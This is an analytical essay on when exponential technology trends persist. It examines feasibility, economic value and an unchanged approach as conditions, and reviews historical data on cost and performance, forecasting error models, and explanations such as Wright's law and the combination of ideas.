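# When exponential technology trends persist: technical feasibility, economic value and an unchanged basic approach

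## The argument and its three conditions

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict how well machines, materials and techniques will perform, and one of its oldest methods is to extend a past trend. The method looks most tempting when performance has grown by a steady percentage every year. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. There are newer cases in AI. David Rein of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the length of the tasks AI models can complete had grown exponentially for roughly five years. He added that there were "big questions" over how well one could expect this to continue.

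No exponential trend continues forever, so anyone who extends one needs a reason to think it will not stop soon. One argument is that a trend continues as long as further improvement is technically feasible, worth paying for, and pursued through the same basic approach, meaning the core design or method that stays fixed while engineers make many small improvements to it.

### Exponentials, logarithmic scales and sigmoids

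A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If a machine's speed starts at 1 and doubles every seven months, it reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 8 after twenty-one. A year contains 12/7, or about 1.71, doubling times, so the speed grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, in a year. Ten doublings take 70 months, just under six years, and multiply the starting speed by 1,024. In general, a quantity with starting value x₀ and doubling time T has the value x₀ · 2^(t/T) at time t.

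On an ordinary graph this curve lies almost flat for years and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to see whether the growth was regular. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

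Gordon Moore drew a line of this kind in 1965 from very little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points on the graph: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components per chip for 1962 to 1965. Moore later recalled, in a piece reprinted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that he simply extended the line for another decade and so predicted a thousand-fold increase. According to Brooks, the prediction held up.

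A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the example of total cases in an epidemic. Cases multiply while almost everyone is still healthy, then growth slows to a stop as fewer people are left to infect. In the simplest sigmoid, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling.

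Suppose the machine above has a ceiling of 1,000, so that its growth follows a logistic curve. After 35 months the exponential stands at 32 and the logistic curve at 31, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 70 months the exponential stands at 1,024 and the logistic curve at about 506. An observer who had seen five clean doublings could therefore infer almost nothing about whether the ceiling existed. *Technological Forecasting*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, says that anyone who extrapolates an exponential has to consider every mechanism that might curtail the growth. The three conditions are a proposal about which mechanisms matter.

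### The argument in premises

A performance trend is a series of measurements over time of how well a technology does its job. The argument is that a technology's trend will continue because it has been steady and the causes of that steadiness are still in place.

The data used to judge whether a trend has been steady are often sparser than a neat line suggests. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who is sympathetic to extrapolation, writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that METR's trend in task length rested on about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a real change of pace from noise. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), confidence should rise when independent trend lines, such as those for computing power and benchmark results, converge, and fall when they diverge.

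The argument depends mostly on its premise about causes. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter of a 2010 report for the US government, gives the standard warning that extrapolation treats the future as a logical extension of the past, and that meaningful extrapolation becomes harder once the forces behind the trend change substantially. The three conditions specify the forces that the chapter leaves unspecified, since each names a cause that could fail.

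Further progress can become infeasible because of a physical limit. Brooks explains that Moore's law lasted so long because a circuit element only has to register yes or no. He compares this to whether there is a pile of sand on a table. Halving the pile repeatedly still leaves a pile, until only a single grain remains, which can't be halved again.

A trend can stop because further improvement has little economic value, even when it is still technically feasible. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an essay for MIT Technology Review (2017), Brooks recalls that $400 or less bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002 and 160 gigabytes in 2007. If storage had doubled every year after that, the same money would have bought 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes and cost much more. Brooks attributes this to storage having become large enough to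 hold any reasonable person's music, apps, photos and videos.

The approach can change, too. Alexander describes the airspeed record as spanning three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, with engineers improving each one until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. After such a change, the old measurements come from a technology that engineers are no longer improving, and it is no longer obvious why they should predict how fast its successor will improve.

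The argument as stated has a gap, because its premise is that the conditions hold now, while its conclusion is about later years. To close the gap, a forecaster has to claim that the conditions will hold for the whole period of the forecast. This replaces one prediction with three, about physics, budgets and engineering practice. That may well be progress, because a physical limit or a budget is often easier to study than a line on a graph.

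### Three readings of "as long as"

People who accept the sentence "the trend continues as long as the three conditions hold" may mean quite different things by it.

Some read the argument as a guarantee that a trend continues whenever all three conditions hold. Anyone who concludes without qualification that a trend will continue needs a claim about this strong. A single clear counterexample would refute it: a trend that stopped while improvement was still possible, worth paying for and pursued by the same approach. Jeffrey Heninger found possible counterexamples when he examined eleven historical data series for AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). Several of the series show little or no improvement for years during the Second World War, which he connects with a large change in research priorities.

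A defender can answer that improvements to tractors, for example, were not worth paying for in those years, given what else the engineers could have been doing. This preserves the guarantee, but if "worth paying for" means only that somebody paid, no stalled trend could ever count against the argument. The value condition also could not help predict whether a trend will continue, because the only way to learn whether the condition held would be to watch the trend. Feasibility, value and sameness of approach all need tests that do not depend on whether the trend continued.

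On another reading, each condition is necessary, so the trend ends if any of them fails. A trend that continued after a condition had failed would refute this reading. The feasibility condition cannot be refuted this way if "possible" means possible by any method, because nothing improves beyond what is possible. The value condition is easier to challenge. Vipul Naik points out in *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014) that the technology bubble of 1998 to 2001 drew heavy investment into Internet infrastructure and semiconductors on false premises, and that the lower costs remained after the bubble burst. Investors must therefore expect demand, but they can be wrong about it for a while.

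An unchanged basic approach does not seem to be necessary for an exponential trend to persist. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes the price-performance of computers as a cascade of S-curves. Each curve belongs to one technological paradigm and levels off as that paradigm exhausts its potential, but the shift to the next paradigm keeps the overall growth exponential. If he is right about computers, the trend survived several changes of method, so trends of that kind do not require an unchanged approach. This conclusion depends largely on how broadly one defines the trend and the approach, since growth in components per silicon chip can end while growth in calculations per dollar continues.

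The most modest reading treats the three conditions as a checklist and claims only that a trend that meets all of them is more likely to continue than one that doesn't. A single case can't refute a claim about probability, so a test needs many trends. Researchers would rate each trend on the three conditions, using only what people knew at the time, and then check whether it continued over the next ten years. Suppose that 60 trends passed and 40 failed. If 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 continued, the checklist would be very informative, because the chance of continuing would be 75% for trends that passed and 25% for those that failed. If 45 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 continued, the chance would be 75% for both groups, and the checklist wouldn't help predict which trends continue.

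Ratings on the three conditions would also have to predict better than a simpler rule. For anyone who does not understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as the default, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. It requires only the trend's start date, so there would be little point in collecting ratings that did not improve on it. Heninger's series are not enough to test this as they stand, because he did no statistical analysis and offered his explanations for the plateaus only as possible contributing factors.

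The checklist reading is the weakest claim of the three and the easiest to defend. It is much weaker than a prediction that the trend will continue.

### Where the conditions come from

The three conditions do not seem to have a single author. The closest thing to a joint statement of them is the list of possible explanations that Heninger attached to his data, which addresses why progress stops. Three of his six factors are failures of the three conditions. Progress may meet a fundamental physical limit, such as the Carnot efficiency (the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work) or a transistor made of one atom. A change in costs may weaken the incentive, as when cheap fuel gives farmers less reason to want an efficient tractor. Or engineers may arrive at the best possible version of a basic design. His other three factors are limits to the scale of the system in which people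 use the technology, reallocations of research effort, and regulation. If these can also stop progress, the three conditions are not jointly sufficient for it to continue.

Writers have often discussed feasibility and value together. Brooks wrote in 2017 that exponentials can collapse when they reach a physical limit or when no economic rationale remains. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, says that physical, thermodynamic and economic constraints will eventually limit the growth of computing power and training data in AI. Naik had already treated feasibility and value as separate questions in 2014, and he covered the economics in more depth than Brooks or *Forecasting*.

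Naik argued that for demand to support an exponential, buyers' desire would have to be proportional to what they already had. Someone who gets x gigabytes for a dollar would be really satisfied only with 3x, however large x was, so the incentive to achieve the next proportional improvement would never weaken. He thought this was a bad description of real people. His own 270-megabyte disk had filled up in the 1990s with ordinary documents and a few games, but he hardly thought about space on the 500-gigabyte machine he owned by 2014. He added that proportional desire would not guarantee exponential growth, since the engineering might still fail. Growth could also be exponential without proportional desire, but people should then be more sceptical of claims that the market will keep paying for it.

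Heninger takes the idea of an unchanged approach from Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981), which describes "technological guideposts", basic designs whose few essential features stay the same while engineers add many small innovations. Progress stops when engineers have reached the best version of a guidepost, and restarts with a new one. Kurzweil gave a similar account of paradigms in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), but he expected the next paradigm to arrive in time to keep the exponential trend going.

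Sahal and Kurzweil, though, used the idea for nearly the opposite purpose. In the argument for extrapolation, an unchanged approach is a reason to expect the trend to continue, because the past rate of improvement is evidence about this method and perhaps about no other. Sahal and Kurzweil held that staying with one approach eventually halts progress until a change of approach revives it. The two views are compatible if they apply over different time scales, since an approach can improve steadily while it has plenty of room left and then plateau near its limit. But then an unchanged approach is little reason by itself to expect the trend to continue. That depends almost entirely on how much further the approach can improve, which is again a question of feasibility.

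In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander goes further than Kurzweil on AI. He expects that if the present kind of language model stops improving, a new paradigm will most likely continue from where it stopped, at the same rate. If so, a forecaster could drop the condition that the basic approach stays unchanged. But this is a conjecture about how quickly laboratories would find and adopt a replacement, and a pause of even a few years would prove it wrong.

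### What the argument leaves out

The three conditions do not include government permission. A government can halt a technology that is feasible, profitable and mature, which is why Heninger's list includes regulation. Alexander also attributes the end of the airspeed record partly to a lack of "economic/regulatory will" to develop anything faster.

The three conditions also leave out the growth of inputs. According to The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), a chip with twice as many transistors once required twice as many engineers to design it. From the 1980s onwards, design software took over much of the detailed work. Without it, by the blog's estimate, Moore's law would have run out in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per device, even though smaller transistors would still have been physically possible, customers would still have wanted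 them, and silicon would still have been the method. The shortage of engineers could be counted as a failure of economic value, because a chip that needs a vast design team costs more than it is worth, but a forecaster who looked only at demand would have missed it. *All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that a model of growth is incomplete until it includes the inputs that cause the growth and how fast they run out.

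None of the three conditions specifies a rate of improvement, which is the most important point for forecasting. Each condition is either met or not, whereas an exponential trend is a claim about how fast something improves. Improvement could therefore slow from exponential to linear, or speed up, while all three conditions still hold. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective computing power may lead to linear growth in AI capabilities, exponential growth or anything in between. If AI systems came to speed up AI research, growth could even be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows.

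Moore's law changed pace in this way. Brooks notes that its doubling time lengthened over the decades from one year to more than two, while chips kept improving and customers kept buying them. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. A forecaster who extended the yearly doubling for another decade could therefore have been right about feasibility, value and approach but still overestimated growth by a factor of 32.

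## How long past technology trends have lasted

Researchers have collected long histories of cost and performance to try to find out how often a steady trend keeps its pace. Their results seem at first to conflict. Those who study unit costs mostly find trends steady enough to forecast from, while those who study performance records find plateaus, stretches with little or no improvement, that often last for decades.

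### Cost trends in large databases

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of annual data on each of 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other fields. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, because that measure applies to very different products. They used hindcasting, in which they chose a past year, fitted a formula only to the data before it, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecast with the actual costs.

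"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. They included a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, or the experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, and errors grew with the length of the forecast. An exponential fitted to data up to 2009 predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

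The two formulas performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and when it does, both predict the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also reports that when Moore's law gave too optimistic a forecast, Wright's law usually did too, and by about as much. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their database, so their hindcasts offer little evidence on whether a cost trend persists once the market shrinks.

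Forecasting errors can also be small when there is very little progress, because a price that barely moves is easy to forecast. Beer, sodium, aluminium and refined cane sugar were among the products whose costs Nagy and colleagues forecast best.

Exponential improvement seems to be common outside computing, although Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates as saying that it is rare and that information technology has confused people about this. In their data, computing differed from other fields in its speed of improvement, but the trend had much the same shape. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, a 2014 working paper published in a journal in 2016, Magee, Basnet and colleagues examined performance in 28 technological domains. In all 28, the logarithm of performance plotted against time fitted a straight line well. When they used the number of patents instead of time,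 the fit was as good in fewer than half of the domains.

A good fit over a whole record is limited evidence that a trend persisted, because a line can fit well even if improvement stopped partway through. Suppose a technology improves by 10% a year for 20 years and then not at all for ten. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in year 20 would have been wrong about the next decade. But a straight line through the logarithms of all 31 yearly values has an r² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.92, and Magee and colleagues counted anything above 0.7 as good. They applied two further statistical tests, but this series would also pass a test of whether the slope differs from zero. Hindcasts are more informative because they use only what a forecaster could have known at the time.

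The rates of improvement differ enormously between fields. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, list average rates for 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. Converted into yearly percentages and halving times, some of them look like this:

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
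| Hard disk drives | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

Some products have no such trend. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the US doubled or tripled over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot.

### Farmer and Lafond's forecasting model

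Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how large an error a forecaster should expect at each distance into the future. Their model works with the logarithm of the cost, y. Every year y changes by the same average amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. If K were zero, the cost would follow a perfect exponential.

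A random walk differs from a straight line fitted to the data because its shocks accumulate. Suppose a shortage of raw material pushes a product's price 20% above its trend. A forecaster using the fitted line expects the price to return to that line, while one using the random walk expects it to decline at the usual rate from the higher price.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the points in between don't affect it. The forecast for h years ahead is the latest value plus h times the estimated drift.

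The error in this forecast has two parts. The shocks of the next h years add up to an error with a variance of hK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the h years, which adds h²K²/m. The total variance is therefore

K² × (h + h²/m)

The two terms are equal when h = m, so when a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, half of the variance comes from error in the estimated slope. A shorter history increases the variance. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 13 with 33 past changes and 30 with five. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 when m is 5 and close to 1 when m is 33.

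Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. They gave the forecaster only the latest five yearly changes each time and made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. The explanation they settled on is that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which changes the variance to

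K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones well, but the researchers chose that value because it produced the match. Estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The researchers leave open whether the model is the right one.

Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that rates of improvement are fairly stable. Their forecasts got better as they lengthened the history they used from 4 years to 16. If rates had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. They detected no bias towards optimism or pessimism in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as would happen if some trends were running out, though few series were long enough to check. Some series contain clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond judge that these are neither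 large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless.

### An error band for solar modules

Solar modules fell in price from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to estimate a drift of −0.10 (a fall of roughly 10% a year) and a volatility, K, of 0.15.

In the simpler formula, the bracketed term five years ahead is 5 + 25/33 = 5.76. Multiplying it by 0.15² gives a variance of 0.130 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Ten years ahead, the bracketed term is 10 + 100/33 = 13.03, the variance is 0.293 and the standard deviation is 0.54. Allowing for runs of shocks raises the two standard deviations to 0.47 and 0.73.

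These are errors in a logarithm, so they turn into factors. A band of two standard deviations either way means multiplying and dividing the central forecast by 2.6 after five years and by 4.3 after ten. The last row of this table is for 2030, the final year of their forecast:

| Years after 2013 | Central forecast per watt | 95% band | Chance of a price above 2013's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | 14% |
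| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 | 5% |

The error band widens with time, but the chance of no progress shrinks because the expected fall in price grows in proportion to time, while the error grows more slowly over these horizons. A forecaster in 2013 could have been fairly confident that modules would be cheaper in 2023 but would have had little idea whether they would cost 10 cents or 80.

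Faster trends have wider bands. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. For DNA sequencing, K was 0.83, so an ordinary shock could push the cost in a year to more than double or less than half its trend value.

### Plateaus in performance records

The eleven series that Heninger collected for AI Impacts look much less orderly. They contain 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted between 5 and 53 years and averaged 21. Overall, these technologies spent almost as much time on plateaus as they did improving.

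The average fuel efficiency of farm tractors rose from 1920 to 1940, then did not improve for the remaining 30 years of the data. In the most abrupt case, lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years. Progress then stopped for 19 years, starting in 1976. Heninger identifies a 45-year plateau in the longest bridge span, beginning in 1937.

AI Impacts published these series as examples of progress stopping, so they aren't evidence of how often progress stops in general. Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without a fixed rule for how flat or long a stretch had to be, so another reader might have marked different ones. He describes progress stopping in only 16 of the 18 cases. The other two are periods when the energy of particle accelerators grew more slowly. Several plateaus, including the one for tractors, were still going on when the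 data ended, so the average of 21 years understates how long plateaus last.

Much of the contrast with the cost data probably comes from what the series measure. Eight of the eleven are records, such as the fastest car or the tallest structure. A record stays flat until someone beats it, and in many of these fields few people try in a given decade. A unit price reflects many sales, and every producer has a reason to lower its costs. A steady fall in the cost of building bridges, for example, would not show up in a record of the longest span.

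### Steps where theory expected S-curves

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that the performance of the technologies they followed improved in irregular steps, rather than along the S-curve described by a common theory of technological change. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) built on this finding with a forecasting contest, using 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer monitors, printers and car batteries. The data for each technology tracked the best product on sale, measured on the attribute that mattered most to buyers.

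Their own model, Step And Wait, assumes that a technology's performance jumps, stays flat for some years and then jumps again. It uses the technology's past and data from the other technologies to estimate the typical size of the jumps and the typical wait between them. They held back the last five years of every series, fitted each model to the rest, and compared the forecasts with the held-back data.

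The exponential model predicted poorly, with a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.27 for the logistic S-curve and 0.20 for Step And Wait. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24. Sood and colleagues then gave the exponential model more information, such as the year each technology appeared and how many rivals it had. This reduced its error to 0.30, still worse than predicting no change.

This is the strongest evidence in the record against extrapolating an exponential over a few years, but part of it follows from the method of measurement. The best product on sale stays the best until someone launches a better one, so a series that tracks the best product has to move in steps. For incandescent bulbs, the average time between steps was nearly 20 years, so a five-year forecast of "no change" will usually be exactly right. For magnetic storage, it was about 15 months, so five years contain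 about four steps, which together look much like a smooth curve. Sood and colleagues also left out cost, so a technology could have become far cheaper between steps without any change in their data.

### Which trends enter the record

None of these collections is a representative sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered both cost and production for at least ten years without gaps. A product can meet that requirement only if its market lasts ten years and someone keeps publishing the figures, so products that fail early are left out.

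Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil, gasoline, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, because costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. That is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would be removed. If a product became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, it would probably drop out of the sample, along with any failed forecast that its cost would keep falling.

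The remaining sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data stops in 1972 because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. The test therefore misses the oil crisis of 1973, which raised the cost of the raw materials for many of those chemicals. Farmer and Lafond found that their results changed little when they discarded half of the technologies at random, but this check can't correct for what the original selection left out.

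The plateau data are biased in the opposite direction, toward overrepresenting plateaus. AI Impacts took its series from Sahal's book and from its own earlier investigation of discontinuous progress, or sudden jumps ahead of a trend. A technology may well plateau for a while after such a jump, as lasers did, so a search for jumps will tend to find plateaus too.

This kind of selection can make almost any share of trends appear to continue. Suppose that 100 trends continued and 100 stalled. A database that includes 90% of the first group and 30% of the second will contain 90 that continued and 30 that stalled, so its users will conclude that 75% of trends continue. If someone collecting failures includes 30% of the first group and 90% of the second, the figure will be 25%.

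People also tend to formulate a law when a technology is improving fastest. Under Kryder's law, an industry rule for hard disks, storage density doubles every 13 months. Over the whole period that Sood and colleagues studied, magnetic storage doubled every 28 months. Over ten years, the first rate gives about a 600-fold improvement and the second about a 20-fold one.

### A rough base rate

The cost data and the plateaus disagree less when both are used to estimate how likely an established trend is to bring less than half of the progress that extrapolation predicts over the next ten years. Progress here is measured on a logarithmic scale.

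Farmer and Lafond's model implies a chance of about 25% for solar modules in 2013. Solar prices were unusually noisy, and with the noise typical of a technology that improves by 10% a year, the chance is about 14%.

The averages from AI Impacts imply 18 stops in about 460 years of progress, or one every 26 years. If a stop were equally likely in each year of progress, a trend would have about a one-in-three chance of stopping within ten years and an 18% chance of stopping within five. A trend that stops within five years and doesn't restart will deliver less than half of the progress predicted for the decade, so the plateau data give an 18% chance of such a shortfall, which is between the two figures from the cost data.

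The agreement is partly luck, given how differently the two groups chose and measured their series. Still, for a technology with a long and fairly steady history, about one in five is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a trend will fall short by half or more over a decade. With a shorter history of only five yearly changes, the 14% chance for a technology with typical noise rises to roughly 25%, though the formula is less accurate for such short series. The calculation from plateaus assumes that old and young trends are equally likely to stop, whereas Lindy's law predicts that old ones are less likely to stop. Eleven series are far too few to settle which is right.

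This base rate applies only to the kinds of technology that people have measured. According to Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), reliable measurements exist for just over 30 technological domains, which cover less than 15% of the patents in the US system. They add that researchers have rarely, if ever, made such measurements for software, so a forecaster who applies the base rate to software is extrapolating from chemicals, hardware and energy.

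## Why performance tends to improve exponentially

A forecaster who knows what causes a particular trend can improve on the base rate for similar trends by checking whether that cause is still present. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which produce exponential improvement only because something else grows exponentially, such as production, research effort or the stock of ideas.

### Experience and growing production

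As a formula, Wright's law relates unit cost, C, to cumulative production, Q, and makes no reference to time:

C = a · Q^(−b)

Here a is a constant, and b measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, then Q = Q₀ · e^(gt), and substituting this into the formula gives

C = a · (Q₀ · e^(gt))^(−b) = C₀ · e^(−bgt)

So cost falls exponentially, at the rate b × g. Sahal was the first to point this out, in 1979, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which estimates b and g for 51 products. For solar modules, b is 0.380 and g is 0.318, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23% and cumulative production grew by 37% a year. Multiplying b by g gives 0.121, equivalent to a fall of about 11% a year, which matches the actual fall in price.

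Fast progress can come from a large b or a large g. Each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of methanol by 47% and the cost of transistors by 44%, so b was slightly larger for methanol. But cumulative production grew by 79% a year for transistors and only 10% for methanol, so transistors became 39% cheaper each year and methanol only 8%. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate production before the records began, and their method gives a higher b to products whose output grows slowly.

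The formula also helps explain why cost trends look smooth. Output varies from year to year, but cumulative output grows more steadily because each year's output is a small part of the total. For black-and-white televisions, the yearly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for cumulative production.

Now suppose that solar factories stop expanding and make the same number of modules every year. After a long period of growth at rate g, cumulative production equals 1/g years of current output. It then rises by a fixed amount each year, so after t years it is 1 + gt times as large, and the cost is

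C = C₀ · (1 + gt)^(−b)

With the values for solar modules, and a starting cost of 100, this gives:

| Years after output levels off | Cost if output had kept growing | Cost with level output | Yearly fall with level output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 11% |
| 5 | 55 | 70 | 5% |
| 10 | 30 | 58 | 3% |
| 20 | 9 | 47 | 2% |

If customers kept buying only as many modules as before, the cost would take 16 years to halve instead of six, and about another century to halve again. The exponential trend would end, even though all three conditions could still hold.

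This calculation assumes that experience lowers costs, but the causation could run the other way. Suppose experience had no effect and solar prices fell at the same rate because of unrelated progress in materials. If every 1% fall in price raised sales by 2.6%, a plot of price against cumulative production would show the same curve, with b = 0.38. But level output would not slow the fall in price. Wright's law would fit the data equally well in either case, and there is some evidence against experience as the main cause. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites Funk and Magee's (2015) observation that some technologies improved significantly with little accumulated production experience. It also cites an argument by Sinclair and colleagues (2000) that experience works indirectly, by raising a firm's expectations of future sales and so giving it a reason to spend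 more on research.

Wright studied aeroplanes of a fixed design, which became cheaper as workers and managers got better at building them. The cost of Ford's Model T, a similar case, followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Later researchers have applied the same formula to whole categories of product, whose designs change over time. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching a kilogram into space fell by 0.34% for each 1% increase in the cumulative payload, or about 21% per doubling, across several generations of rocket. An experience curve can evidently continue through changes of design, but workers' skill at building one rocket cannot then fully explain it.

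### Trial and error in a connected design

Wright's law is only an observed regularity, but *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives a law of the same form from a simple model of trial and error.

In the simplest version of the model, a product has one component, whose cost c lies between 0 and 1. Engineers repeatedly try a new design with a random cost and keep it if it is cheaper. The chance of this is c and the average saving when it happens is c/2, so the expected saving per attempt is c²/2. Halving the cost cuts the expected saving to a quarter, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts, the average cost is 1/(1 + t).

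Real products have parts that depend on each other. If a factory replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt, the steps before and after it may have to change as well. In the full model, an attempt changes a component together with all the components that depend on it, d of them in total, and engineers keep the change only if the combined cost of the group falls. That is rarer when d is large, because several parts have to turn out well at once. After many attempts the cost falls in proportion to

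t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts in total when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 3, and 64 times as many when d is 6. A value of 3 means that cost falls by about 21% with each doubling of attempts, close to the 20% per doubling of production that is typical of real experience curves.

Some components in a design can also have more links than others. The component that is slowest to improve then becomes a bottleneck and eventually makes up most of the cost. If several components are equally slow, their delays average out and progress looks steady, but if there is only one, the cost barely changes for a long time and then drops sharply when somebody improves it. This could explain some of the steps and plateaus in the historical record, though McNerney and colleagues did not test their model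 on such cases.

The variable t counts attempts, and the model doesn't specify how many attempts engineers make in a year. With d = 3, halving the cost every five years requires total attempts to grow eightfold every five years, or 52% a year. If engineers made the same number of attempts every year, progress would slow as it did for the solar factories with level output. So the model gives a reason for Wright's law, but it yields a steady exponential trend only if attempts also grow exponentially.

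The model also assumes two of the three conditions: component costs can fall arbitrarily close to zero, with no physical floor, and the links between components never change. In practice, engineers often redesign a product so that its parts interfere less with each other, and McNerney and colleagues expect the rate of improvement to rise when they do. In the model, a change of approach matters because it changes d, which could make progress faster or slower.

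### Ideas that combine into new ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, tried to directly explain exponential growth in performance over time. They start from a pool of working ideas that inventors in every field can draw on. Engineers have used one such idea, sending light down a fibre by bouncing it off the inside walls, in telecommunications, microscopes and fingerprint readers.

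In each step of the simulation, inventors try to combine every idea with one other, so the number of attempts is half the number of ideas. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool of ideas grows by 12.5% per step. The number of attempts rises in proportion to the pool, so the growth is exponential.

This growth could continue forever only if inventors could reuse the same few ideas without limit. Basnet and Magee consider that unrealistic, so they let each new idea use each basic idea at most once. Under this rule, n basic ideas allow 2ⁿ − 1 possible ideas. Five basic ideas allow 31, ten allow 1,023 and 20 allow about a million. The number of ideas therefore grows along a sigmoid, which levels off as the combinations run out.

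In the model, science raises the ceiling by adding new basic ideas. Each one roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, and at 12.5% per step the pool takes about six steps to double. So exponential growth can continue as long as a new basic idea arrives about every six steps, or the pool is still far below its ceiling. When Basnet and Magee started with five basic ideas and added new ones quickly, the pool grew at close to the full rate. When they added them slowly, the pool repeatedly stagnated, and its average growth rate fell by about two-thirds.

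All fields share the same pool, so the model needs another reason why some improve faster than others. Basnet and Magee give two. The first, taken from McNerney and colleagues, is that products with more links between components absorb new ideas more slowly. The second is that performance responds more strongly to design changes in some technologies than in others. Making the features of a chip 10% smaller raises its computing speed per unit of volume by more than a third, because speed and density both benefit. Making a combustion engine 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by 10% at most. This difference alone would make chips improve at least three times as fast as engines. They actually improve about seven times as fast, and comparing two technologies isn't enough to test the model anyway. The evidence on links is better. In separate work with patent data, Basnet and Magee found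 that fields with fewer interactions between components tend to improve faster.

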